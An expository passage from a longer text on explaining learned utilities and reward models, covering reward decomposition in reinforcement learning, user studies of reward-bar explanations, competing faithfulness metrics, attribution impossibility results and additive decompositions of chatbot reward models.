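A program can find MSX⁺ by adding the largest advantages first. This greedy method always finds the smallest set because each contribution is a fixed number. The greedy rankings in the previous section could go wrong because each feature's value depended on which others were already on the list.

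The short answer can omit a feature that contributes to the preference. If the robot compares A with a delivery that took 20 minutes but otherwise matched B, the disadvantage on time falls to 3. Clearance alone now outweighs it, so the short answer leaves out noise, even though noise still contributes the same 2 points. Anyone who reads many short answers to estimate how much weight the robot gives noise will therefore underestimate it. The full lists are better for this purpose.

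Omar Khan, Pascal Poupart and James Black had already published a stricter definition in 2009. It assumes the worst possible value for every reason the explanation leaves out. The robot would then have to mention its battery too, because clearance and noise add up to 6 and the worst case for time and battery is also 6. Juozapaitis and colleagues prefer to use the model's actual values because the preference depends on them.

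How much shorter the answer gets depends on the problem. Erwig, Fern and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, tested an earlier version on a simulated agent that collects fruit on a grid while avoiding lightning. The agent had nine kinds of reward, one for each of eight fruits and one for lightning strikes. In the vast majority of comparisons between two moves, a single kind of reward was enough to justify the choice. For example, moving right instead of left had an expected gain of 0.14 from one fruit, which outweighed expected losses of about 0.12 on everything else.

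### When the contributions are predictions

Erwig's agent compares moves instead of finished states, as most agents trained by reinforcement learning do. They rate each action with a *Q-value*, Q(s, a), the total discounted reward to expect after taking action a in state s and then following the policy. If the reward is a sum of several types, such as a fuel cost and a crash penalty, one can learn a separate Q-value for each type c. The explanation then compares two actions:

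Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a) over all types c

Δ_c(s, a₁, a₂) = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

This split does not need the independence conditions that a sum of utility curves needs. The expected total of several rewards is always the sum of their expected totals, as long as all are for the same policy. A crash penalty can therefore depend on speed, position and heading in any way and still have its own bar in the chart.

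However, each contribution is now a forecast. Suppose the delivery robot must choose between a short, crowded corridor and a long, empty one. A contribution of −3 for clearance in the crowded corridor would be a forecast that the robot will lose 3 points by passing close to people later. This forecast may be wrong. It also depends on how many people are there and how the robot will steer around them, so it can change when the policy changes, even if the reward stays the same.

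Juozapaitis and colleagues show how badly wrong it can be. They compared three training methods that all move Q_c(s, a) towards r_c + γQ_c(s′, a′), where r_c is the reward of type c just received, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. The methods differ only in the next action, a′, that they assume:

| Method | Assumed next action |
|---|---|
| HRA | for each reward type, the action that is best for that type alone |
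| drQ | the action with the highest total over all types |
| drSARSA | the action chosen in training, including random exploration |

Hybrid reward architecture (HRA) is a 2017 design for speeding up learning. Each of its forecasts assumes that the agent will spend the rest of its time pursuing one type of reward. The agent can't do that for every type at once, so the forecasts may not describe anything it will do.

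The researchers tested the methods in Cliffworld, a small grid with cliffs, a monster, gold and treasure, where they could calculate the true values exactly. They measured how far each method's learned values were from the true values for its own policy. Neural-network versions of drQ and drSARSA ended with almost no error and found the best route. HRA's values had a large error, and its agent kept moving right into a wall until the episode ended, even though it was directly below a treasure worth 15 points.

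The chart of the agent's values showed why. Moving up would earn the 15 points and end the episode. For moving into the wall, the treasure forecast was based on the agent going up next, which is worth 0.99 × 15, or 14.85, but the gold forecast was based on it fetching gold instead. If the gold forecast were 9 points, say, hitting the wall would appear to be worth 23.85, more than moving up. The agent then faced the same choice again, so it kept hitting the wall and never collected either reward.

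Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that drQ avoids this problem. If a table stores a separate value for every state and action, and training meets the usual conditions, each forecast converges to its true value under the best policy. The proof doesn't cover neural networks. drSARSA's forecasts are correct for the agent as it behaved in training, when it sometimes acted at random, but people normally run the finished agent without that randomness. Training with less exploration doesn't solve this, because an explanation also needs good forecasts for the actions the agent rejects.

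In a second test, a simulated lunar lander, the charts also showed that some of HRA's forecasts for penalties were hugely positive, which is impossible because penalties can only be negative. The optimiser had produced small positive values early in training, and later updates amplified them. Impossible signs like these are easy to check for, but only if each type of reward has its own value.

The other problem was that near the landing pad, the successful landers' choices depended almost entirely on shaping rewards for speed and distance, and hardly at all on the crash penalty. Exact potential shaping changes the value of every action in a given state by the same amount, so it would cancel out when actions are compared. Such large contributions therefore mean that the shaping didn't have that form or that the learned values were inaccurate. In either case, the engineers learned that the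 lander was mostly following the rewards they had added to help it learn.

### What people learn from the charts

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested these explanations on 124 people with no training in AI. They watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects each turn. One group saw bars for six types of expected reward, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones. A second saw *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect the agent's values. A third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's move before seeing it and any explanation. At the end they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

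People who saw reward bars, with or without the maps, gave better descriptions than people who saw no bars (p = 0.012). But of the four groups, only the one that saw both bars and maps did significantly better than the one that saw neither. Of the 46 people who mentioned that the agent was trying to maximise its score, 36 had seen the bars.

The bars also showed that the agent predicted heavy penalties for damaging its friends even when it was attacking an enemy, although its finished policy never attacked friends if it had another option. Anderson and colleagues traced this to SARSA training, in which the agent had sometimes attacked friends at random. Only eight participants noticed the problem, and all eight had seen the bars.

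Better descriptions didn't reliably lead to better predictions. Accuracy varied greatly between decisions, and no group improved with practice. In one case, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and everyone who had seen only the reward bars guessed wrong. On three other decisions, people with both explanations did worst and people with neither did best. Some of those with both tried to use everything they had seen, although picking the weakest enemy would have been right for at least one of the three decisions. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Sanneman and Shah warn that someone may understand every weight and still not know what a robot will do, which seems to apply here.

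Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, asked the narrower question of whether people can work out an agent's priorities. Participants studied agents that drove on a motorway or played Pacman, and judged which of two rewards each agent prioritised, such as driving fast or keeping to the right-hand lane. After screening, 127 people remained in the driving study and 159 in the Pacman study. Half of the conditions included reward bars. The researchers showed participants either a random sample of situations or a selection made by HIGHLIGHTS, a summary method that picks moments when the choice of action matters most.

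Reward bars improved people's answers in both studies, with p below 0.02 for driving and below 0.001 for Pacman. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pacman, and only without bars. Combining HIGHLIGHTS with bars was no better overall than showing bars with randomly chosen situations, though it may have helped when an agent's priorities were close together. For a driving agent that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, people with both were right 55% of the time, against 44% with bars alone, but the confidence intervals overlap a lot. In the driving study, people who saw bars gave better answers but were no more confident or satisfied than the others, so asking people whether the explanations were helpful would not have revealed the benefit.

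Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task suited reward bars unusually well. In the Pacman study, the researchers decided what each agent preferred partly by looking at its Q-values, the same numbers that the bars display. Some of the bars' advantage in that study may therefore have come from participants reading the answer directly from the chart. Participants with bars also saw still images, while the others watched videos.

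These agents were also trained with HRA, which complicates how to interpret the bars. Septon and colleagues say that the bars reflect the agent's true decision-making. This is correct in the sense that an HRA agent picks the action whose bars have the highest total. But the bars can still be poor forecasts of the reward the agent will receive, as the gold in Cliffworld shows, so this kind of explanation can be faithful to the agent's choice and still be wrong about its consequences.

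### Comparing two journeys instead

Reward bars require a reward that is already divided into meaningful parts. If the reward is a single opaque network, a system can show examples instead. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* presents part of a trajectory next to an alternative that starts from the same state, and gives the average reward for each. If a car that drives straight has an average reward of 4 and one that swerves towards the next lane has 2, the reader can guess that the reward penalises swerving.

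A search program generates the alternatives and rates each pair by six criteria. It favors a large difference in reward, similar journeys, short journeys, a pair unlike those already shown, a starting point where the choice of action matters, and an alternative the agent might plausibly follow. Similarity matters because if two journeys differ in both time and clearance, it is unclear which difference changed the score.

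The evaluation used a neural network in place of human readers. The researchers trained it on 800 pairs from a simulated rescue in a burning building, then tested how well it predicted rewards for journeys it hadn't seen. It did much better with pairs from the more effective of two search methods than with randomly generated pairs, but the correlation between its predictions and the true rewards never exceeded 0.60. The criterion that helped most was a large difference in reward. That result may not carry over to people, and it comes from a single learned reward in one environment.

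A search that favours large differences also tends to miss evidence that a network ignores a feature. For the robot whose network ignores noise, the most revealing pair would differ only in noise and get equal scores, but the search would rarely pick it. An inspector who wants to know whether a feature counts should directly request a comparison of two states that differ only in that feature.

### Naming the dimensions and letting people correct them

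Films, moral dilemmas and chatbot responses don't come with a list of features like the robot's. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) uses a language model to make one. The model writes reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condenses them into a short list of named dimensions, such as humour and emotional depth for films. It then judges which option in a pair ranks higher on each dimension, and a Bradley–Terry fit turns these judgments into scores. For each dimension, a regression finds the direction in the options' embeddings that best predicts the scores. The method models a person's utility for an option as a weighted sum of the option's positions along these directions, so each named dimension has its own contribution.

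The names also allow people to correct the model. After someone chooses between two films, the program takes the three dimensions on which the films differ most and states what it would infer about each, for instance that the person likes humour. In one version of the experiment people could confirm or remove each statement, and in another they could change it to any of five levels from "prefer to skip" to "love". These answers supply some of the reasons that a bare choice leaves out. The program averages the responses into a set of weights θ̄, then finds the weights θ that minimise

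−Σ log σ(margin of the chosen option) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

The first term is the usual loss for comparisons, the second keeps the weights small, and the third pulls them towards what the person said.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method on 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films. Each person made 20 choices, and the method used ten dimensions in both domains. Without any corrections, the named dimensions predicted people's choices better than ten random directions did, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. The named dimensions also did at least as well as the ten directions along which the options vary most, which is a better sign because random directions are an easy baseline to beat.

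The corrections had mixed effects on accuracy but pleased people every time:

| Corrections | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Preference for the corrected summary (six-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, confirm or remove | +4.5 | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas, choose a level | +2.3 | +0.64 |
| Films, confirm or remove | −0.7 (not significant) | +1.07 |
| Films, choose a level | +2.6 | +1.37 |

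In the third row, people clearly preferred one summary of their tastes even though it was no better at predicting their choices. The comparison isn't exact, because the summaries used settings fixed in advance, while the accuracy figures use settings tuned afterwards. But the result fits the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations. People may simply like a summary that repeats what they have just said.

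The dimensions cover about 15% of the variation between options for dilemmas and films, and only 6% for chatbot responses. Each dimension is a direction that a regression found and a language model named, so the one named for humour may also include other things that tend to go with humour.

Klein's 1987 proposal already let users correct an explanation. A manager who thought material costs should count for more could select the stated weight of 20% and double it. The program would then shrink the other weights in proportion and show how the ranking of options had changed. In both systems, a correction may mean that the model was wrong about the person, even if the explanation described the model accurately.

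### Questions the answer leaves open

None of these explanations accounts for the learned curves or rewards themselves. The robot can report that 2 m of clearance instead of 0.5 m was worth 4 points. If the customer asks why the first half-metre of that increase is worth 3 points and the next metre only 1, the utility contains no answer, because the curve's shape came from people's choices and the way the training algorithm fitted them. Similarly, the bars in the strategy game showed that the agent expected to harm its friends, but the researchers had to examine the training method to learn why.

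The contributions also don't show whether a feature matters for its own sake. In the lunar lander, speed and distance had the tallest bars, but the chart didn't show that engineers had added them only to encourage safe landings. Similarly, the delivery robot's point for battery charge could reflect a preference for gentle driving, and only a test that varies the two separately would show which it was. A language model could give a fluent answer without such a test, but showing whether its stated reasons match what drives its choices requires separate evidence.

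## What makes such an explanation faithful, and how is that tested?

People call an explanation of a preference "faithful" when it matches the model's choices on familiar data, when it predicts how those choices change if someone alters the inputs, or when it describes the computation that produces them. An explanation can match the familiar data perfectly and still fail at the other two. Each of the three needs its own kind of test.

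### Right choices, wrong weights

Suppose x₁ is 1 if the delivery robot kept 2 m from pedestrians and 0 if it kept only 0.5 m, while x₂ is 1 if it ran quietly and 0 if it ran loudly. In every logged delivery, x₁ and x₂ are equal. The utilities 2x₁, 2x₂ and x₁ + x₂ then all give 2 points to the considerate deliveries and 0 to the rest, so they predict the same choices with the same probabilities. If one of them is the model and another is the explanation, no amount of logged data will expose the mistake. Two new deliveries will:

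| Delivery | 2x₁ | 2x₂ | x₁ + x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m, loud | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 m, quiet | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Chance of choosing the loud one at 2 m | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

Anyone with access to the trained model can score these two deliveries in seconds, even if the robot has never made either. The formula that training produces depends on the training method, because the logged choices can't determine it. For example, a penalty on squared weights favours x₁ + x₂, because 1² + 1² is less than 2² + 0².

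An explanation can rank most pairs correctly with badly wrong weights, even when the features are unrelated. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes pointed out that X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80 when X and Y are uncorrelated. If both features follow normal distributions, an explanation that swaps their weights will still rank about 80% of pairs correctly. If X and Y have a correlation of 0.9, the figure rises to 95%.

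Dawes was mainly interested in predicting outcomes, such as students' grades, rather than other people's choices. In one study, 80 graduate students predicted the grades of 90 others from ten measures, and their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real grades. Linear models of each judge reached 0.50. Dawes and a colleague also tried random weights with the correct signs, which averaged 0.51. Equal weights reached 0.60, and the best possible weights reached 0.69. Many different weights therefore predict about equally well, so an explanation's accuracy is weak evidence that its weights are right.

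### Right on every input, wrong about the computation

Testing on new inputs exposes many wrong weights, but it can't always show how a model reaches its choices. Suppose another robot records three yes-or-no features of each delivery: whether it kept its distance, ran quietly and saved battery. The robot compares two deliveries on distance first. If only one kept its distance, the robot chooses that one and stops. Otherwise it compares them on noise, and it looks at battery only if they match on noise too.

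A weighted sum with weights of 4 for distance, 2 for quiet and 1 for battery picks the same delivery as the robot in all 28 pairs that can be made from the eight possible deliveries. This is because 4 is more than 2 + 1, and 2 is more than 1.

Suppose one delivery kept its distance but was loud and used a lot of battery, and another did the opposite. The robot looks only at distance and chooses the first. The sum gives the winner +4 for distance, −2 for noise and −1 for battery, a margin of 1. A reader would wrongly conclude that the decision was close and that noise and battery counted against the winner. In 16 of the 28 pairs, the sum adds or subtracts points for at least one feature the robot never looked at. Changing the inputs and recording the choices can't reveal this, because the sum predicts every choice correctly.

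Timing the robot or logging which readings it requests could reveal more. But even a full set of scores wouldn't prove that a model adds, because a robot could produce the same scores by looking up the eight totals, from 0 to 7, in a stored table. Ruling that out requires examining the robot's internal parts or interfering with them.

Psychologists met the same problem when they modelled human experts. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, fitted weighted sums to people's judgments. One judge rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information, and the best weighted sum correlated at 0.948 with the ratings. After allowing for the judge's inconsistency, Hoffman considered the prediction virtually perfect. Yet he warned that even with perfect prediction "one cannot conclude that the mental process has been 'discovered'". For example, X +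 Y and √(X² + 2XY + Y²) involve different operations but give the same result whenever X + Y isn't negative.

Hoffman called such models *paramorphic*, a term from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula but different structures, so a chemist who knows only the formula can't tell them apart. Similarly, a model can describe someone's judgments correctly at one level without revealing the underlying process.

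Hoffman describes a psychologist who rated people's sociability from eight personality scores. The psychologist told an interviewer that he looked for overall patterns, considered some scores in pairs and paid little attention to middling values. A model that followed this description correlated 0.88 with his ratings, while a weighted sum of the scores correlated 0.91. This is only one person, and it doesn't prove that he was adding scores in his head. But it shows that a sum nobody believes is the real process can predict at least as well as a model that follows the person's own account.

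This didn't trouble Hoffman, who thought a model that predicts well was enough for scientific purposes. That seems right for many uses of a learned utility. Someone who only wants to know which deliveries the strict-order robot prefers can use the weights 4, 2 and 1. The real computation matters more when something in the robot changes. For example, if its battery gauge stops working, it can still decide 24 of the 28 pairs, while a robot that adds all three features can't compute any scores.

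### Three ways to grade an explanation

Researchers have proposed many formulas for measuring faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares three of the best known. Let s(x) be the model's score for input x, φ a list of contributions and R a short list of important features.

Infidelity(φ) = average over changes I of [φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I))]²

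Sufficiency(R) = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

Comprehensiveness(R) = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

*Infidelity* compares the fall in score that the explanation predicts, φ·I, with the actual fall after subtracting I from the input, and lower is better. *Sufficiency* measures how far the score falls when only the listed features are kept. Lower is better here too, since those features should be enough to keep the score up. *Comprehensiveness* measures the fall when those features are removed, and higher is better because removing features that matter should make the score fall sharply.

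Infidelity depends heavily on which changes are tested. The network described earlier gives 6 points for 2 m of clearance and ignores noise, while the surrogate gives 4 points for clearance and 2 for quiet. In the log, clearance and noise always change together. When both get worse, the surrogate correctly predicts that the network's score will fall by 6, so infidelity is 0. If the test changes one feature at a time, the surrogate is wrong by 2 points each time and its infidelity is 4. The same formula can therefore measure how well an explanation fits familiar data or how well it predicts the effect of new changes.

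To compute sufficiency and comprehensiveness for the delivery robot, we can replace the removed features of the slow, considerate delivery A with those of the fast, rude delivery B. A scores 2 and B scores 0. If the explanation lists clearance and noise, keeping only those features gives a score of 6, so sufficiency is −4. Removing them gives a score of −4, so comprehensiveness is 6. Both results are excellent. If the explanation instead lists time and clearance, the two largest contributions, sufficiency is 3 and comprehensiveness is −1. An explanation therefore does worse on both measures when it mentions the chosen delivery's biggest drawback. That is reasonable if the explanation is meant to list only what supported the choice, but an inspector probably wants to know about the drawback.

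In both cases, sufficiency and comprehensiveness add up to 2, the margin of A over B. Their sum always equals the margin when the utility is additive and both measures use the same replacement values, because each feature's contribution counts toward exactly one of them. The two measures therefore always agree on which of two lists is better.

When features interact, the measures can disagree. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with a model that has four on-off features and scores 20 when all are on. Switching off features 1 to 4 separately lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three explanations, using each one's top two features as its short list:

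| Contributions listed | Top two | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The explanation in the top row predicts each separate change exactly, so it has the best infidelity. It is the worst on the other two measures, because features 1 and 2 without the others give a score of only 1. The list with features 2 and 3 scores best on sufficiency, and the one with 3 and 4 scores best on comprehensiveness. Any two of the three measures rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders.

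None of these measures can detect the problem with the strict-order robot. Shanklin and colleagues analyse eight measures in all, and each uses only the model's scores on chosen inputs. If two models give the same score to every input, an explanation will get the same results on all eight measures for both, even if the models work differently inside.

### Choosing a test to fit the purpose

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that it is a mistake to look for a single correct measure of faithfulness. An explanation can be accurate only if its meaning is clear, and a list of features can mean several things. For example, "clearance and noise" could mean the features that were necessary for the choice or the features that were sufficient for it. The purpose of the explanation has to determine which meaning is right, and the test should follow from that meaning.

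Their main example is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse someone credit. It has to state the principal reasons, which must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons by Shapley value. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points of risk, but only in combination. Missed payments independently add 3 points, and recent credit inquiries independently add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 points equally, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. But fixing either the short history or the heavy credit use would remove all 4 points, more than fixing either problem on the notice. If the lender had the wrong figure for the applicant's credit use, the applicant would have no reason to check it based on the notice.

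Measuring the effect of fixing each problem separately can miss how problems interact. If a penalty applies when either of two problems is present, fixing just one changes nothing, so the method assigns no effect to either. Shanklin and colleagues therefore argue that the purpose supports comparing the applicant with someone close to the approval threshold, but doesn't settle how to treat interactions.

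The same approach works for the robot. An inspector who wants to know whether the utility will discourage loud running should change only the noise and check how well the explanation predicted the result. A customer who asks which advantages were enough to outweigh the long trip needs a test of sufficiency. Choosing the test before seeing the results is safer, because someone who chooses afterwards can pick whichever measure makes the explanation look best.

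### Inputs the model has never seen

All these tests change or remove features, so, like partial dependence and shuffling, they can produce unnatural inputs. Deleting words from a chatbot's response may leave a fragment unlike anything in the reward model's training data. If the score falls, the deleted words may have mattered, or the model may be reacting to the broken text.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build this concern into their definition of faithfulness. An explanation is faithful, for a stated set of changes and a tolerance ξ, if it meets two conditions:

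- **Agreement:** |actual change in output − predicted change| ≤ ξ for every change in the set.
- **Validity:** the training prepared the model for the kinds of input that these changes produce.

They satisfy validity by training a language model on text with some words replaced by a special mask. The model learns to handle missing words, so masking a word afterwards is a fair test. One could similarly train the robot's utility with the noise reading masked in some deliveries.

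Under this definition, an explanation is faithful only with respect to the stated changes. It can be faithful when one feature changes at a time and unfaithful when two change together, so anyone who calls an explanation faithful should say which changes they mean.

Validity can conflict with the need to separate correlated features. The log where clearance and noise always agree contains no loud deliveries at 2 m, yet only this kind of input shows whether noise affects the model's score. A policy may also make such deliveries often if loudness saves time, and it will learn from the model's score even if that score is arbitrary. An inspector should therefore test the states that a policy could reach, even if the model was not trained on them.

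Attribution methods can also introduce patterns of their own. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained two small language models to classify random sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. There was nothing to learn, and the models performed at chance level. With an unbiased method, the token ranked most important should have been equally likely to appear in any position. On one of the models, however, a simple gradient method gave the top rank disproportionately often to tokens near the beginning of the sequence. Integrated gradients spread the top ranks more evenly across positions but tended to rank full stops above commas. Because the methods disagreed about the same models, at least some of these patterns came from the methods. One could run the same check on a learned utility by training it on choices made by coin toss and testing whether the explanation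 still tends to rank the same feature highest.

### What one number per feature can't show

People often read a positive attribution as meaning that more of the feature would raise the score, and a zero as meaning that the feature doesn't matter. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that neither reading is safe in general. Their theorem covers every method with two properties:

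- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to f(x) minus the average of f over a baseline, such as the training data.
- **Linearity:** if f is a sum of curves, each feature's attribution depends only on its own curve and that feature's values.

Integrated gradients and the usual form of Shapley values have both. The theorem also assumes that the baseline includes some values of the feature outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. It requires the class of possible models to be flexible enough to take the shapes in question near x and be piecewise linear elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks can.

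Now take any two ways the model might behave near x, such as rising or falling as the feature increases. Suppose someone uses only the attribution to decide which is true. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here sensitivity is the chance that the rule recognises a falling model, and specificity is the chance that it recognises a rising one, each for the model that the rule handles worst. No rule can guarantee a better combination than tossing a coin, which gives 0.5 for both.

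An example with one feature shows why. Completeness then makes the attribution equal to the height of the feature's curve at x minus the curve's average height. Suppose two robots' clearance curves both have a height of 3 points at 1 m, but one is rising there and the other is falling. We can change each curve at clearances far from 1 m so that its average over the log is 2. Clearance then has an attribution of +1 at 1 m for both robots, although a little more clearance would raise one robot's score and lower the other's.

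The guarantee fails only in the worst case, and a user who knows more about the model can do better. If the model is linear, for example, these methods recover its behaviour correctly. But Bilodeau and colleagues show that the problem also arises in models that aren't contrived. For functions of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution, the attribution at x = 1 has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time for a range of baselines.

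They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard data sets and tested whether explanation methods could predict if raising a feature slightly would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near x sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

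These results are poor partly because the method didn't suit the question. The networks' inputs changed by at most 10% of a feature's range, while Shapley values compare an input with an average over the data. From the robot's contribution of −5 for time, a reader can correctly predict what would happen if delivery A took 10 minutes instead of 30, but not how much it would gain by taking 29. The time curve does show that gain. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to an additive utility if the reader sees the whole curves, but it does if the reader sees only one number for each.

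The alternative that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend is to query the model repeatedly. To test whether the output responds to a feature, one scores n random changes within a distance δ and checks whether any moves the output by a noticeable amount. If the output can change at most L times as fast as the feature, n queries detect an effect of size ε with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

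and never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries give a detection rate of 92% for one feature. For ten features changing together, they estimate that a rate above 90% takes about 20,000 queries. For a utility with a few named features, then, it is often easier to test the question directly than to infer the answer from an attribution.

### True to the model or true to the data

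Correlated features also raise the question of whether an explanation should be faithful to the model or to the data. Conditional Shapley values, unlike interventional ones, can credit a feature that the model ignores. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that each version is right for some purposes.

A linear model trained on health records from 25,535 people used age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement to predict who would die within five years. Conditional Shapley values also gave importance to body mass index, which the model never received, because it is correlated with the model's inputs. This is wrong as a description of those inputs, but it could help an auditor who suspects that a model is using permitted features to reconstruct a forbidden one. The auditor could also check the correlations directly.

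Chen and colleagues tested both versions on loan applications. They ranked the features behind each applicant's predicted risk of default, then set up to ten of the top features to their average values, one after another. The predicted risk fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking. This isn't surprising, because in a linear model a feature's interventional value is its weight times its distance from the average:

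φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

This is exactly how much the score changes when the feature moves to its average. The test therefore confirms that interventional values measure this change, but doesn't show that they are better in general.

In a second test, Chen and colleagues used real measurements of gene activity to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional values found more of the 40 genes because they shared credit with correlated genes that the model had dropped. Here the researcher wants to learn about biology, and the model is only a means to that end. Chen and colleagues found that a different linear model, which spreads its weights over correlated genes, could also share the credit without conditional values.

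Chen and colleagues recommend that most explanations of AI systems be true to the model, which suits someone checking what a robot's utility function will reward. Someone studying the people who trained the robot has more reason to look at the data, but conditional values still can't show whether people care about a feature or whether it merely correlates with one they care about.

### When the model is itself a sum

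An additive utility avoids many of these difficulties. The delivery robot with four curves looks up four values and adds them, so its contributions match its choices, predict the effect of any change to its features, and describe how it calculates a score from those features.

A model that reads raw text can also compute its output as a sum. Madsen and colleagues built Steerling-8B, a language model that scores each possible next word by adding contributions from named concepts and an unnamed remainder. The decomposition is exact because the model uses these same contributions to produce its output. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. It isn't a reward model, but its design suggests that researchers could build one whose score is a sum of concept contributions, without a ready-made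 table of features.

Showing that an explanation's arithmetic is right doesn't establish that its features are labelled accurately. Madsen and colleagues describe *concept leakage*, in which a variable labelled "sports" also carries information about gender. The variable's contribution would still predict exactly how the output changes when someone changes the variable, but a reader would misunderstand what the model was responding to.

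Correlated features can also mislead someone who reads the curves as advice. Each curve shows the effect of changing one feature while the others stay the same, but in practice the others may change too. On the robot's curves, slowing down from 10 minutes to 20 lowers its score by 2 points. If the slower robot also becomes quiet, it gains 2 points for noise and its total score doesn't change. The time curve is correct, but a customer who expects the slower delivery to score worse will be wrong.

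Finally, the contributions explain only the utility, not the policy. If the robot makes delivery B because its route planner never found A, the contributions will still pass every test that queries the utility, but they won't explain why the robot chose B. Testing whether the utility explains the robot's behaviour requires comparing the deliveries it makes with the others it could have made, to see whether it usually picks the one with the highest utility.

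## Do the contributions match what drives a reward model's score?

A chatbot's reward model takes in raw text, so it has no table of features like the delivery robot's. Its last step, however, is a sum. Engineers usually build a reward model by taking a language model and replacing its final part, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single score. By that point the network has turned the prompt and response into a long list of numbers called the *last hidden state*, h. The score is

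r = w · h + b

where w is a fixed list of weights, b is a constant, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Any way of splitting h into a sum therefore splits the score as well.

### A sum over the parts of the network

A language model builds up h gradually. Each layer adds the outputs of two parts to a running total: an *attention* part, which brings in information from other words, and an *MLP*, a small network that processes each word position separately. Multiplying every addition by w gives

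r = w · h₀ + Σ over layers ℓ of (w · attn_ℓ + w · mlp_ℓ) + b

where h₀ is the starting total. Nadaf built the reward-lens software around this formula. It is exact as long as one treats a rescaling step just before the readout as fixed.

An exact sum need not show what would happen if a part changed. Suppose three parts of a reward model respond to politeness. Part 1 detects it, adds 0.5 points and sends a signal to later layers. Part 2 adds 4 points if it receives the signal. Part 3 is a backup that adds 4 points if it receives the signal and part 2 has added nothing. A polite response scores 4.5:

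| Part | Contribution | Fall in score without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the part with the largest contribution doesn't change the score, yet the whole score depends on a part that contributes little. A contribution measures only what a part adds directly to the total, but removing the part also changes what later parts do.

Removing a part is also an imperfect test of its importance. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) warns that the test can understate a part's importance when later parts compensate for its absence. Part 2 does supply most of the score whenever the network runs normally. The contributions can therefore be correct even when the two columns disagree, but in that case they aren't a reliable way to predict the effect of a change.

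### What happened when Nadaf swapped the parts

Nadaf compared contributions with effects in two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, which each have 64 parts, two in each of 32 layers. While the model processed a preferred response, Nadaf replaced one part's output with its output for a rejected response to the same prompt and recorded how far the score moved. If contributions predicted these effects, ranking the 64 parts by contribution and by effect would give similar orders, with a rank correlation near 1.

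| Pair tested | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the largest contributions came from the last three MLPs, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points. The largest effects came from the first two MLPs, at 30.31 and 11.53 points, and the first attention part, at 6.09.

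Each correlation comes from a single pair of responses, so the result could look different on other pairs. Nadaf calculated contributions for about 695 pairs per model, at 10 seconds per pair, but a full set of swaps took around 30 minutes per pair.

The largest effect is also suspiciously large. Replacing the entire preferred response with the rejected one would lower the score only by the gap between them, which averaged 6.4 points for Skywork's helpfulness pairs, but swapping one early MLP moved the score by nearly five times as much. The later layers were probably processing a mix of the two texts, so the unnatural input may have caused part of the effect. ArmoRM's weights depend on the prompt, so it has no single w. Nadaf's software by default uses an average of 19 directions instead, which makes the contributions for that model only approximate.

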